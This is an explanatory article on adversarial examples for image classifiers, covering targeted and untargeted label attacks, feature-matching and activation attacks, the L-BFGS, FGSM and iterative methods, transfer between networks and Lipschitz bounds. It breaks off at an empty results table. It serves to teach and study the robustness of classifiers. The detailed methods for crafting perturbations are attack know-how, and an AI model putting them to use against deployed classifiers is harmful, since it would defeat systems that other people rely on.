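# Label-targeted adversarial examples for image classifiers, and how they differ from attacks on hidden layers

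## What an attack on an image classifier can aim at

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "aeroplane". An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that the program mislabels it although a person still sees what was there before. Szegedy and colleagues reported such examples for deep neural networks in December 2013. Researchers have since published many methods for making them, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) collects more than one hundred from a single branch of the subject.

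The change added to the picture x is called the perturbation. Some authors write it as r and others as δ, so the altered picture is x + r or x + δ.

Most attacks target the label. A smaller group targets the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the pixels and the label. Both kinds often produce a wrong label and can look the same from outside, but they do different things inside the network. This matters in practice when another program uses the hidden layers, for example to write captions.

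### From pixels to a label

A 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph of a dog has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so the network receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Many papers, including *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), rescale them to lie between 0 and 1.

The numbers then pass through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds some constants and applies a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The results are the layer's activations. The full list of them at layer k for image x is the representation of x at that layer, written φ_k(x). Representations in early layers stay fairly close to the pixels, while those in late layers depend more on what the picture shows.

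The last layer produces one score for each class. These scores are the logits, Z(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_i = exp(Z_i) / Σ_j exp(Z_j)

The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability.

Suppose the network has only three classes, and the logits for the photograph are 2 for "dog", 1 for "cat" and 0 for "aeroplane". Softmax converts these to probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so the predicted label is "dog".

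### The loss and its gradient

An attacker needs to measure whether a change to the picture is helping. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to a given label. For the photograph, the loss for "dog" is −ln 0.665, or 0.41, and the loss for "aeroplane" is 2.41. The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

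Engineers train a classifier by adjusting its weights until the loss for the correct labels is small. An attacker changes the input image instead, without changing the weights.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture has one entry for every pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. If the entries for two values are 0.5 and −2, then raising the first value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005, and raising the second by the same amount lowers the loss by about 0.02. An attacker who wants a higher loss therefore raises the first value and lowers the second. These estimates hold only for small changes, so many methods take a step, compute the gradient again and repeat. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all 150,528 entries in one backward pass through the network.

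The backward pass starts at the logits, where the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the list of probabilities with 1 subtracted at the stated label. For the label "dog", this gives −0.335 for the dog logit, +0.245 for cat and +0.090 for aeroplane. The quickest way to raise the loss is therefore to lower the dog logit and raise the cat logit much more than the aeroplane logit. This is consistent with a criticism that *FDA* (Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu, 2019) repeats from earlier work, that attacks which accept any wrong label tend to produce a similar class, such as terrier for an image of a hound.

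An attacker can take the gradient of any single number computed from the network's activations, as long as the computation is smooth enough. One such number is the distance between two hidden-layer representations. If the attack uses this distance, the backward pass starts at the hidden layer and doesn't involve the logits.

### How large a change is allowed

A perturbation has to be small, and Carlini and Wagner describe three widely used ways to measure its size. An example of a perturbation to three grey pixels is δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04).

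- The L0 norm counts the altered pixels. Here it is 2.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value, here 0.04.

The perturbation (0.05, 0, 0) has the same L2 norm, a smaller L0 norm and a larger L∞ norm, so which of the two is smaller depends on the norm used.

The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation allowed under a stated norm. For example, *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (Rusu, Calian and colleagues, 2022) tests classifiers of small pictures with an L∞ budget of 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the original scale of 0 to 255, an attack may change every colour value in the picture by up to 8 levels at once, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

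Rusu and colleagues also used an L2 budget of 0.5, which is not equivalent to the 8/255 budget. Their images come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel images with 3,072 colour values each. Changing every value by the full 8/255 produces a change with an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget.

Authors also express the limit in different units. Ganeshan and colleagues write ε = 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is the same as 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues use 16/255, which they describe as common practice for their kind of attack and which allows perturbations up to twice as large.

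Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these norms measures what a person notices, and they take no position on which is best. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) prefer L∞ to L2 in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, but they also accept that better measures of visible difference exist.

### What the attacker can reach

Computing a gradient requires knowledge of the network's architecture and weights, which the attacker has in a white-box attack. Carlini and Wagner assume this access throughout. It lets the attacker calculate any quantity in the network, including every activation, but the attacker can still affect the network only through the input image.

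In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot inspect the network. Some attackers can send it pictures and see the scores it returns, while others see only the label. An attacker can also compute the adversarial example on a network they do have, called the surrogate, and then use it against the one they cannot inspect. If the example works there too, it has transferred.

Whether an attack works on a second network depends on the attacker's goal. An example computed to make the first network label a dog "aeroplane" may make the second label it "cat", which is a success if the attacker wanted any error and a failure if the attacker wanted "aeroplane". *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) therefore reports the rate of any error and the rate of the intended error separately.

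### Five objectives

In the table, y is the correct label, t is a wrong label the attacker has chosen, g is a second picture, and h_k is the part of the network after layer k. In every row, δ must stay within a size limit. In the first four rows, x + δ must also remain a valid picture, with every value between 0 and 1.

| What the attacker wants | Name | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | Untargeted label attack | maximise loss(x + δ, y) |
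| One chosen wrong label | Targeted label attack | minimise loss(x + δ, t) |
| The hidden representation of another picture | Feature-matching attack | minimise ‖φ_k(x + δ) − φ_k(g)‖₂ |
| A damaged hidden representation | Feature-disrupting attack | maximise ‖φ_k(x + δ) − φ_k(x)‖₂ |
| A wrong label, through a change to the activations | Activation attack | minimise loss(h_k(φ_k(x) + δ), t) |

A perturbation can help an untargeted attack while hindering a targeted one. The photograph in the earlier example has logits 2, 1 and 0. If a perturbation raises the cat logit from 1 to 3, the label becomes "cat" and the untargeted attack succeeds. But the loss for "aeroplane" rises from 2.41 to 3.35, so an attacker who wanted that label is worse off than before. Carlini and Wagner call untargeted attacks strictly less powerful because an attacker who can reach any chosen label can try them all and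 keep the result closest to the original image.

In a label attack, the attacker can also require the label t and search for the smallest δ that produces it, instead of fixing the budget and optimizing the loss. Szegedy and colleagues posed their problem this way.

In a feature-matching attack, the attacker chooses a guide image, g, and alters x until its activations at layer k resemble those of g. The objective contains no label. Sabour and colleagues introduced the method and call the altered images feature adversaries. The classifier still tends to give the altered image the guide's label, because everything after layer k depends on the image only through φ_k, the representation at that layer. If the two representations were identical, the logits and the label would be too. In practice the match is approximate, and the label changes if the altered representation falls on the guide's side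 of the class boundary.

An attack that produces a target label does not necessarily match the hidden-layer features of a particular image. Each label corresponds to a whole region of possible representations, which Sabour and colleagues describe as large and potentially unbounded. A label attack can stop anywhere in that region, even at a representation unlike that of any ordinary picture of the target class, whereas feature matching aims for one particular representation.

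In feature disruption, the attacker wants the representation to stop being useful and does not aim for any particular new one. The simplest objective, given in the table, pushes the representation away from its starting point. Ganeshan and colleagues measure the damage more specifically, with an attack that weakens the activations that were strong for the clean picture and strengthens those that were weak.

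The activation attack changes the network's hidden activations instead of the picture. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) show the difference in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* with a simplified network whose output is a weighted sum of its hidden activations, w · φ(x). A change to the picture gives w · φ(x + δ), where δ is a list of pixel values. A change to the activations gives w · (φ(x) + δ), where δ is a list of activation values. The activation attack therefore leaves nothing in the picture for a person to notice, and its budget cannot be compared with a budget of 8/255 on pixels.

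An attacker who changes activations directly needs more than the usual white-box access, because he has to write into the network while it runs. There may also be no image within the pixel budget, or no image at all, that would produce the altered activations. The attacker's goal can still be an ordinary one, as in Gupta and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, which seek one chosen wrong label.

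### Names that mislead

"Label-targeted" can describe any attack whose objective concerns the label output, including untargeted attacks, or only attacks that seek one chosen label. Sabour and colleagues use "label adversary" in the broader sense, for any image made to produce a wrong label.

The word "targeted" on its own is also ambiguous. For Carlini and Wagner, the target is a label. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026), the target is a "threat image", and the altered picture's representation must approach that of the threat image. This makes the method a feature-matching attack. Inkawhich and colleagues pick a target class and judge success by the label, but they minimise a distance between activations, so their attack falls between the two.

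Authors use "representation attack" and its near-synonyms (feature, latent or activation attack) even more loosely, for copying another picture's representation, damaging a representation, or editing the activations directly. A paper's formula is a better guide than its title. The attacker changes the picture if δ is inside the brackets of φ, as in φ(x + δ), and changes the activations if δ is outside, as in φ(x) + δ.

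By this test, the "Activation Attack" of Inkawhich and colleagues is a feature-matching attack, because it alters pixels rather than editing the activations directly. Gupta and colleagues use "representation attack" to mean a direct edit to the activations. *LatentPoison* (2017) also describes a direct edit, but to the compressed code from which a second network rebuilds a picture.

A few methods combine the two operations. The "latent adversarial attack" in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) first finds a change to a hidden layer that would produce a wrong label, then looks for a change to the picture that has the same effect on that layer, and repeats both steps. The result is an altered picture, so it is an adversarial example in the ordinary sense.

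## The 2014 discovery

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a change too small to see could make a deep network give a photograph a wrong label of their choosing. They presented the work in 2014 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. ICLR (2024) named it runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on attacks and defences.

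The altered photographs are the best-known part of the paper, but much of the rest concerns the hidden layers.

### Evasion attacks before 2014

Spam filters and malware detectors are classifiers too, and people had been trying to get past them for years. In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, described a general way to do this with gradients. (The later date is that of the online copy.)

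The classifiers compute a score g(x), which is positive for a malicious sample and negative for a legitimate one. The attacker starts with a malicious sample and changes it step by step in the direction that lowers g fastest, while staying within a fixed distance of the original. This works on any classifier whose score has a gradient, including small neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with the widest possible margin.

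In one demonstration, Biggio and colleagues attacked a linear SVM that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. They allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels over 784 pixels, or about 6 levels per pixel on average. The SVM classified the altered 3 as a 7, although the image looked only faintly like a 7. They then added a term to the attack's objective that favoured resemblance to real 7s, and the image became a visible mixture of 3 and 7.

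The more practical test used PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past a linear SVM. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had to train a surrogate on only 100 samples. Plain gradient descent was less effective against neural networks, because g was almost flat for many malicious files and gave the attacker no direction to follow. Adding the resemblance term provided a direction in those cases.

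Biggio and colleagues limited how much a sample could change and looked for the most confident error within that limit. They reasoned that if a sample only just crossed the decision boundary, a defender could stop it by moving the threshold slightly. Szegedy and colleagues, working with deep networks and photographs, looked for the smallest change that would produce the target label.

### The optimization problem

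For an image x with m pixel values and a target label l, Szegedy and colleagues posed this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here f gives the network's label for a picture, and the last condition keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. If the network already gives x the label l, the solution is r = 0, so the problem matters only when l is a different label.

The condition f(x + r) = l is awkward for an optimizer. As the pixels change, the label stays the same for a while and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with the loss for l, which changes gradually:

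minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The constant c sets how heavily the method penalizes larger perturbations. The method finds an approximation of the smallest perturbation, because the loss of a deep network generally isn't convex (shaped like a single bowl). If the loss were convex, the method would find the smallest perturbation exactly.

To solve the second problem they used box-constrained L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, which is a poor guide to how far to step. A method that also uses the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes, can take long steps where the surface is nearly straight and short ones where it bends. But for a picture of 150,528 values, the full table of curvatures has about 22.7 billion entries. L-BFGS avoids building this table by estimating the curvature from a stored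 record of the last few steps and how the gradient changed over each. "Box-constrained" means that the search stays within the permitted pixel values.

Tabacof and Valle (2015) used the same optimizer in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, with a memory of 15 steps and a limit of 150 iterations. They also note that accepting any wrong label makes the original problem non-convex, even for a linear classifier. The pictures that a linear classifier gives the same label form a convex region, but the regions for all the wrong labels combined generally do not.

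### Which value of c gives the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues write that they search for the minimum c > 0 at which the altered picture gets the label l. Taken literally, with c multiplying the size of r, the search should be for the maximum c, because a larger c favors a smaller r.

A one-pixel image with value 0 shows why. Suppose there are two classes, and the logit for l starts 2 below the other logit and rises by 10 relative to it for each unit of r. The label changes once r passes 0.2. The loss for l is ln(1 + exp(2 − 10r)), and minimising c·r plus this loss gives the following results.

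| c | Best r | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | l |
| 1 | 0.42 | l |
| 4 | 0.24 | l |
| 6 | 0.16 | unchanged |
| 9 | 0 | unchanged |

When c is small, the perturbation's size adds almost nothing to the objective, so the optimizer keeps reducing the loss long after the label has changed. As c rises towards 5, the best r falls towards 0.2. Above 5 the attack fails, so the smallest successful perturbation comes from the largest c at which the attack still works.

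This is true of any network, as long as the optimizer finds the true minimum. Let r₁ be the best perturbation for c₁, and r₂ the best for a larger constant c₂. Since each is the best for its own constant:

c₁|r₁| + loss(x + r₁, l) ≤ c₁|r₂| + loss(x + r₂, l)

c₂|r₂| + loss(x + r₂, l) ≤ c₂|r₁| + loss(x + r₁, l)

Adding the two lines cancels the losses and leaves (c₂ − c₁)(|r₂| − |r₁|) ≤ 0. Because c₂ is larger than c₁, |r₂| cannot be larger than |r₁|.

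The phrase "minimum c" is probably a slip, since it would be right if the constant multiplied the loss. Tabacof and Valle multiply the loss by a constant, C, and look for the lowest value that works. They begin with a tiny C, double it until the attack succeeds, and then narrow the gap between the values that fail and those that succeed. Dividing Szegedy and colleagues' formula by c gives |r| + (1/c) × loss, so the lowest C corresponds to the highest c.

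Later descriptions differ on how to choose c. Carlini and Wagner correctly choose the c that gives the smallest distance. Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, repeat the "minimum c". *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the attacker raising c until the attack succeeds, but with its formula, an attacker whose first attempt fails has to lower c.

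### The ostrich images

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which networks sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS to alter photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their figure "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The researchers chose the examples at random and had to magnify the perturbations ten times to make them visible in print.

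They measured distortion as the root mean square change, the square root of the average squared change per pixel value. It averaged 0.006508 over 64 examples on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 grey levels. A change of this size across 150,528 values has an L2 norm of about 2.5.

They also attacked QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters trained on some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. They trained a car detector on the activations of its last layer without changing the rest of the network. Small changes to pictures of cars stopped the detector from recognising them. A network can therefore be vulnerable to this attack even if its hidden layers never learned from labels.

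### The digits, and a comparison with random noise

More detailed measurements came from MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The table gives the average distortion needed to reduce each classifier's accuracy on the training digits to zero. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training, and an autoencoder is a network that learns features by compressing and rebuilding its input.

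| Classifier | Test error on unaltered digits | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Linear on autoencoder features | 1.9% | 0.086 |

These distortions range from about 15 to 36 grey levels, or roughly 9 to 22 times as much per pixel as in the ostrich examples. The L2 norms are much closer. A distortion of 0.058 over 784 pixels has an L2 norm of 1.6, compared with 2.5 for the photographs. The change to a photograph is spread over 192 times as many values, so each one changes far less.

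The classifier that needed the largest distortion was also the least accurate, misclassifying a fifth of the unaltered test digits. The table also shows that depth cannot be the only cause, because the linear classifiers have no hidden layers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) later made linearity their main explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*.

Random noise reduced accuracy much less than adversarial changes did. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise, an independent random change to each pixel, with a standard deviation of 1. This distorted the digits about sixteen times as much as the adversarial changes and made them hardly readable for a person, but accuracy was still 51%, compared with zero on the adversarial digits.

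Geometry explains part of the difference. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 on 784 pixels has a length of about 28, but its direction is random, so it typically extends only about 1 along any fixed direction. An adversarial perturbation with a distortion of 0.063 has a length of about 1.8, all of it in a direction that leads to a wrong label. The noise usually moves the picture less in that direction, even though it is much larger overall.

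### Networks that the attack had not used

Szegedy and colleagues next tested the altered digits on networks other than the one they had attacked. Examples computed on the network with layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in the network with layers of 100. Examples computed on the smaller network caused a 6.6% error rate in the larger one. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, larger than either perturbation, caused no errors in either network.

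Examples computed on the linear classifier with strong weight decay caused the highest error rates, 48.1% and 47% in the two networks with hidden layers. But these examples also had the largest distortion, more than twice that of the examples computed on those two networks, so the rates are weak evidence that the distortion's direction was better.

All of these classifiers had learned from the same digits. To find out whether that mattered, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained three new networks. Networks A and B learned from one half and had layers of different sizes. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the other half. The table shows how B and C performed on test digits altered to fool A.

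| Change to the test digits | Errors by B (same half as A) | Errors by C (other half) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum distortion for A, 0.062 | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same perturbations enlarged to 0.1 | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.06 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 2.8% | 2.7% |

C misclassified 2.1% of unaltered test digits, so A's minimum-distortion examples raised its error rate by less than 4 percentage points. A small increase is expected because these examples lie just past A's boundary, and C's boundary is in a slightly different place. Enlarging the perturbations pushed many more examples past both boundaries. Szegedy and colleagues describe the enlargement as 40% on average, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of about 67%.

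Transfer also depended on which network they attacked. When they computed the examples on C and enlarged the distortions to 0.1, A misclassified 27% of the images and B misclassified 50%.

All these figures count any wrong label as a success, so they are evidence for untargeted transfer only. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2014), in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, describes the test as whether the second network also gives the chosen label l, but the tables do not include that result. Only later work measured how often a chosen label carries over.

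### What single hidden units respond to

The paper begins with a different experiment, on what the activations of hidden units mean. Earlier researchers had tried to understand a hidden unit by collecting the pictures that activated it most. If those pictures all contained a round stroke, for example, they concluded that the unit detected round strokes.

Szegedy and colleagues repeated this with random directions, which are weighted combinations of units, and collected the pictures with the highest values along each one. For a layer with activations (2, 1, 0), the first unit alone has a value of 2, while the value along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2.

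On both MNIST and AlexNet, the images that most strongly activated a random direction had as much in common as those that most strongly activated a single unit. For one random direction on MNIST, these images were digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and that individual units have no special status.

However, the evidence is only visual. Shalizi points out that people readily find a common theme in random collections, and he asks how much meaning they would see in a random set of training pictures of the same size. The experiment shows that single units look no more meaningful than random directions, but without such a control it doesn't show that random directions carry meaning.

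Akhtar and Mian recall that researchers at the time were beginning to treat the distance between two pictures' deep features as a good measure of how different the pictures look. The ostrich images are counterexamples, because an altered photograph can look the same as the original to a person even though the final representations of the two are on opposite sides of a class boundary.

### Training on altered activations

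Szegedy and colleagues also tried training a network on adversarial examples. Their network had two hidden layers of 100 units each and classified MNIST digits. During training they kept a pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced some of them with new ones, and mixed the pool with the ordinary digits.

Training on adversarial examples helped only when the researchers made them for each layer's outputs, and not just for the pixels. They kept a separate pool of examples for every layer and used it to train the layers above. In the notation used earlier, those upper layers received φ_k(x) + δ. Later activation attacks use the same operation, but here it was a training method. Examples for the higher layers seemed much more useful than those for the input or lower layers.

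The test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and around 1.3% for dropout, which switches off random units during training. MNIST has 10,000 test digits, so the gain over dropout is only about ten digits. Szegedy and colleagues call the results preliminary. They measured these error rates on unaltered digits, so the results do not show that the network had become harder to attack.

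Goodfellow and colleagues returned to the question with a faster attack and got mixed results. Szegedy and colleagues had used sigmoid units, whose activations always lie between 0 and 1. In networks whose activations have no upper limit, training made the activations so large that a perturbation of fixed size hardly mattered, and altering the input usually worked better. Altering the input and altering hidden layers worked about equally well in networks with bounded activations. Their best results with hidden layers never involved the last one, which has only a linear classifier above it and so little capacity to learn resistance.

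### How much each layer can magnify a change

Another part of the paper asks how far a small change to the picture can move the activations. A function φ has a Lipschitz bound L if, for every picture x and perturbation r,

‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

A Lipschitz bound limits the change in a function's output to L times the length of the change in its input. With L = 3, a perturbation of length 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. The smallest L for which the bound holds is the function's Lipschitz constant.

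For a layer that multiplies by a weight matrix W, adds constants and applies ReLU, one valid bound is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector. The constants cancel when one output is subtracted from another, and ReLU never moves two values further apart. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, never increases distances either. Multiplying the bounds of successive layers gives a bound for the network. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) say they believe this was the first such bound for a neural network.

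For AlexNet's five convolutional layers, Szegedy and colleagues obtained 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and for its three fully connected layers 3.12, 4 and 4. The product of the first five is about 15,900, which limits how far the representation after the last convolutional layer can move. The product of all eight is about 793,000. (AlexNet also has normalization layers, which they treat with a separate formula and leave out of the list.)

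With this figure, an ostrich perturbation of length 2.5 could move the logits by at most 2 million. The logits in the earlier dog example were 2, 1 and 0, so a bound this large rules out almost nothing. The largest possible movement may be smaller than the bound, because the next layer may shrink the directions that one layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first value by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged.

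Scaman and Virmaux studied this loss of precision and proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard for a network of two weight layers with ReLU between them, so no efficient method is known or expected. They also worked out an idealized case where each layer stretches mainly one direction and these directions are unrelated from layer to layer. The product is then too large by a factor of about π for each activation layer, or roughly 100 for five weight layers and 3,000 for eight. Real layers are not independent in this way, so they treat it as a best case for improving the bound.

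Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared their own theoretical bound for AlexNet's convolutional layers with measured ratios of squared output change to squared input change. Their bound was about a thousand times higher than the largest local ratio they found numerically, which was around 1. Across ImageNet pictures, they observed a ratio of only around 0.001. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) still uses the product of layer bounds as the simplest upper limit, together with a lower limit estimated near the data.

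A small bound L is much more informative. Suppose the correct logit leads every other logit by at least M. If the list of logits moves by a distance d, the gap between two of them can shrink by at most √2 × d, so no perturbation shorter than M / (√2 × L) can change the label. For the dog photograph, where M = 1, this guaranteed distance is 0.71 if L = 1, but less than a millionth if L = 793,000.

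Szegedy and colleagues state that small bounds guarantee that no adversarial examples can appear, but this is true only if L is small compared with M. For example, dividing the last layer's weights and constants by 100 divides both L and every logit by 100, so the labels stay the same and the same pictures fool the network.

Shalizi makes a different objection, that the Lipschitz constant describes the whole space of possible inputs. One steep region far from any real photograph can make the constant large, whereas adversarial examples lie very close to real photographs. Szegedy and colleagues describe their figures as upper bounds that do not explain why adversarial examples transfer. They suggest penalising each layer's bound during training as a possible remedy.

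### Are adversarial examples isolated pockets?

Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network could do so well on test pictures if nearly every one has an adversarial example close by. As a possible explanation, they suggested that adversarial examples form low-probability "pockets", which lie near almost every picture but which ordinary pictures almost never fall into. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. Every interval on the number line, however short, contains fractions, but a number chosen at random from the interval is almost certainly not a fraction.

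The noise experiments support the claim that random changes seldom produce an adversarial example. But the comparison with rational numbers cannot be literally right, because logits change continuously with the pixels. If the wrong logit leads by M at an adversarial picture, every picture within M / (√2 × L) of it also gets the wrong label, by the same calculation that shows an ordinary picture keeps its label under small changes. The calculation doesn't show whether that distance is large enough to matter.

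Szegedy and colleagues' transfer results suggest that adversarial examples do not lie in extremely thin pockets. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations for networks A, B and C to 0.1, each network still misclassified 100% of the examples computed on it. Lengthening the perturbations by about two thirds would probably have moved the examples out of such pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues moved step by step along one adversarial direction and found an unbroken stretch of wrong answers, and they reject the idea of fine pockets.

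Tabacof and Valle tested the idea with random noise. They computed 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a linear one and a convolutional one for MNIST, and OverFeat, a deep network for ImageNet photographs. They then generated 100 noisy copies of each image at every noise level, with variances from 1/32 to 32 times that of the original perturbation, and checked whether the label stayed the same.

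The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original perturbation before all the copies lost their adversarial label, especially for OverFeat, so adversarial images occupy more than thin pockets or isolated points. The results varied a lot from one image to another, and some adversarial images lost their label at low noise levels. The labels of the unaltered pictures were much more stable under noise.

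## The fast gradient sign method and its repeated versions

Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack computes many gradients for each picture, which made it too slow for training networks on large numbers of adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient and takes one step. They derived the method from a linear model.

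### The best perturbation for a linear model

A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the score w · x. A perturbation changes this score by w · δ. Under an L∞ budget of ε, each entry of δ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the other entries are. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker therefore adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative:

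δ = ε · sign(w)

With weights (0.5, −2, 1) and ε = 0.1, the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and the score rises by 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.35. In general, the score rises by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. For n weights with average absolute value m, the rise is εmn.

A colour photograph of the size described earlier has 150,528 values. If the average weight size is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the score moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the attacker chose the signs at random instead, most of the contributions would cancel. With every weight of size 0.01, the score would typically move by 0.007 × 0.01 × √150,528, or about 0.03. Both perturbations change every pixel value by the same amount, but the first moves the score almost 400 times as far.

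Goodfellow and colleagues chose the L∞ norm because images have limited precision. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels and discards anything finer, so changes smaller than one level should not affect a classifier's output. The calculation shows how such changes can still have a large effect on a linear model with enough inputs.

### From a linear model to a network

A deep network is not linear, but its loss is roughly linear over a short enough distance. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, then

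loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g · δ

The gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the best perturbation under this approximation is

δ = ε · sign(g)

In the earlier example with gradient entries of 0.5 and −2, FGSM changes both values by the same amount, ε, although the second affects the loss four times as much. An L∞ budget limits each value separately, so changing the first value less would not allow a larger change to the second. Under an L2 budget, the best step is proportional to the gradient, so values change more where the gradient entries are larger in magnitude.

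In the paper's best-known figure, a change with ε = 0.007 makes GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. On GoogLeNet's input scale, this ε is about one grey level, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

Goodfellow and colleagues also measured error rates on whole test sets. In a maxout network, which appears twice in the table, each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

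| Test set and classifier | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, linear softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

An ε of 0.25 is 64 grey levels, so these changes to the digits are easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the size by arguing that an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the altered digits easily. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full ε and does not look for the smallest change that works, so the L2 norm of the perturbation can reach 0.25 × √784 = 7, compared with about 1.6 for the changes that Szegedy and colleagues found for a small network. Preprocessing gave the CIFAR-10 pixel values a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the 0.1 in that row is not a tenth of the usual range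 from 0 to 1.

### Stepping towards a chosen label

FGSM as described so far is untargeted, because it raises the loss for the correct label y and leaves open which wrong label replaces it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, also give a version for a chosen label t:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, t))

The plus sign becomes a minus because the attacker now wants to lower the loss, which raises the probability of the chosen label t.

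The dog photograph from earlier shows the difference. The gradient of the "aeroplane" loss with respect to the logits is +0.665 for dog, +0.245 for cat and −0.910 for aeroplane. A step down this loss pushes mainly towards a higher aeroplane logit, and also towards lower dog and cat logits. A step up the "dog" loss would instead push the cat logit up more than the aeroplane logit.

### Repeating the step

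A gradient is reliable only for small changes, so in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) take many small steps and compute a new gradient before each. They call this the basic iterative method. Each step changes a pixel value by one grey level. After each step they clip the picture, moving any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 3 can end up anywhere from 0 to 11, because pixel values cannot go below 0.

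They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, rounded to a whole number. With ε = 8 this gives 10 steps, two more than a pixel value needs to reach the edge of its allowed range.

Untargeted attacks tend to produce a class similar to the correct one, so Kurakin and colleagues added the iterative least-likely-class method to cause a more striking error. The attacker targets the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the clean picture, perhaps "aeroplane" for a dog, and repeats the step that lowers the loss for that label.

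The table uses figures from *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* to compare these attacks on Inception v3, another ImageNet network. It shows the share of pictures that the network still labelled correctly, with ε in grey levels. Without an attack, the share was about 78%.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
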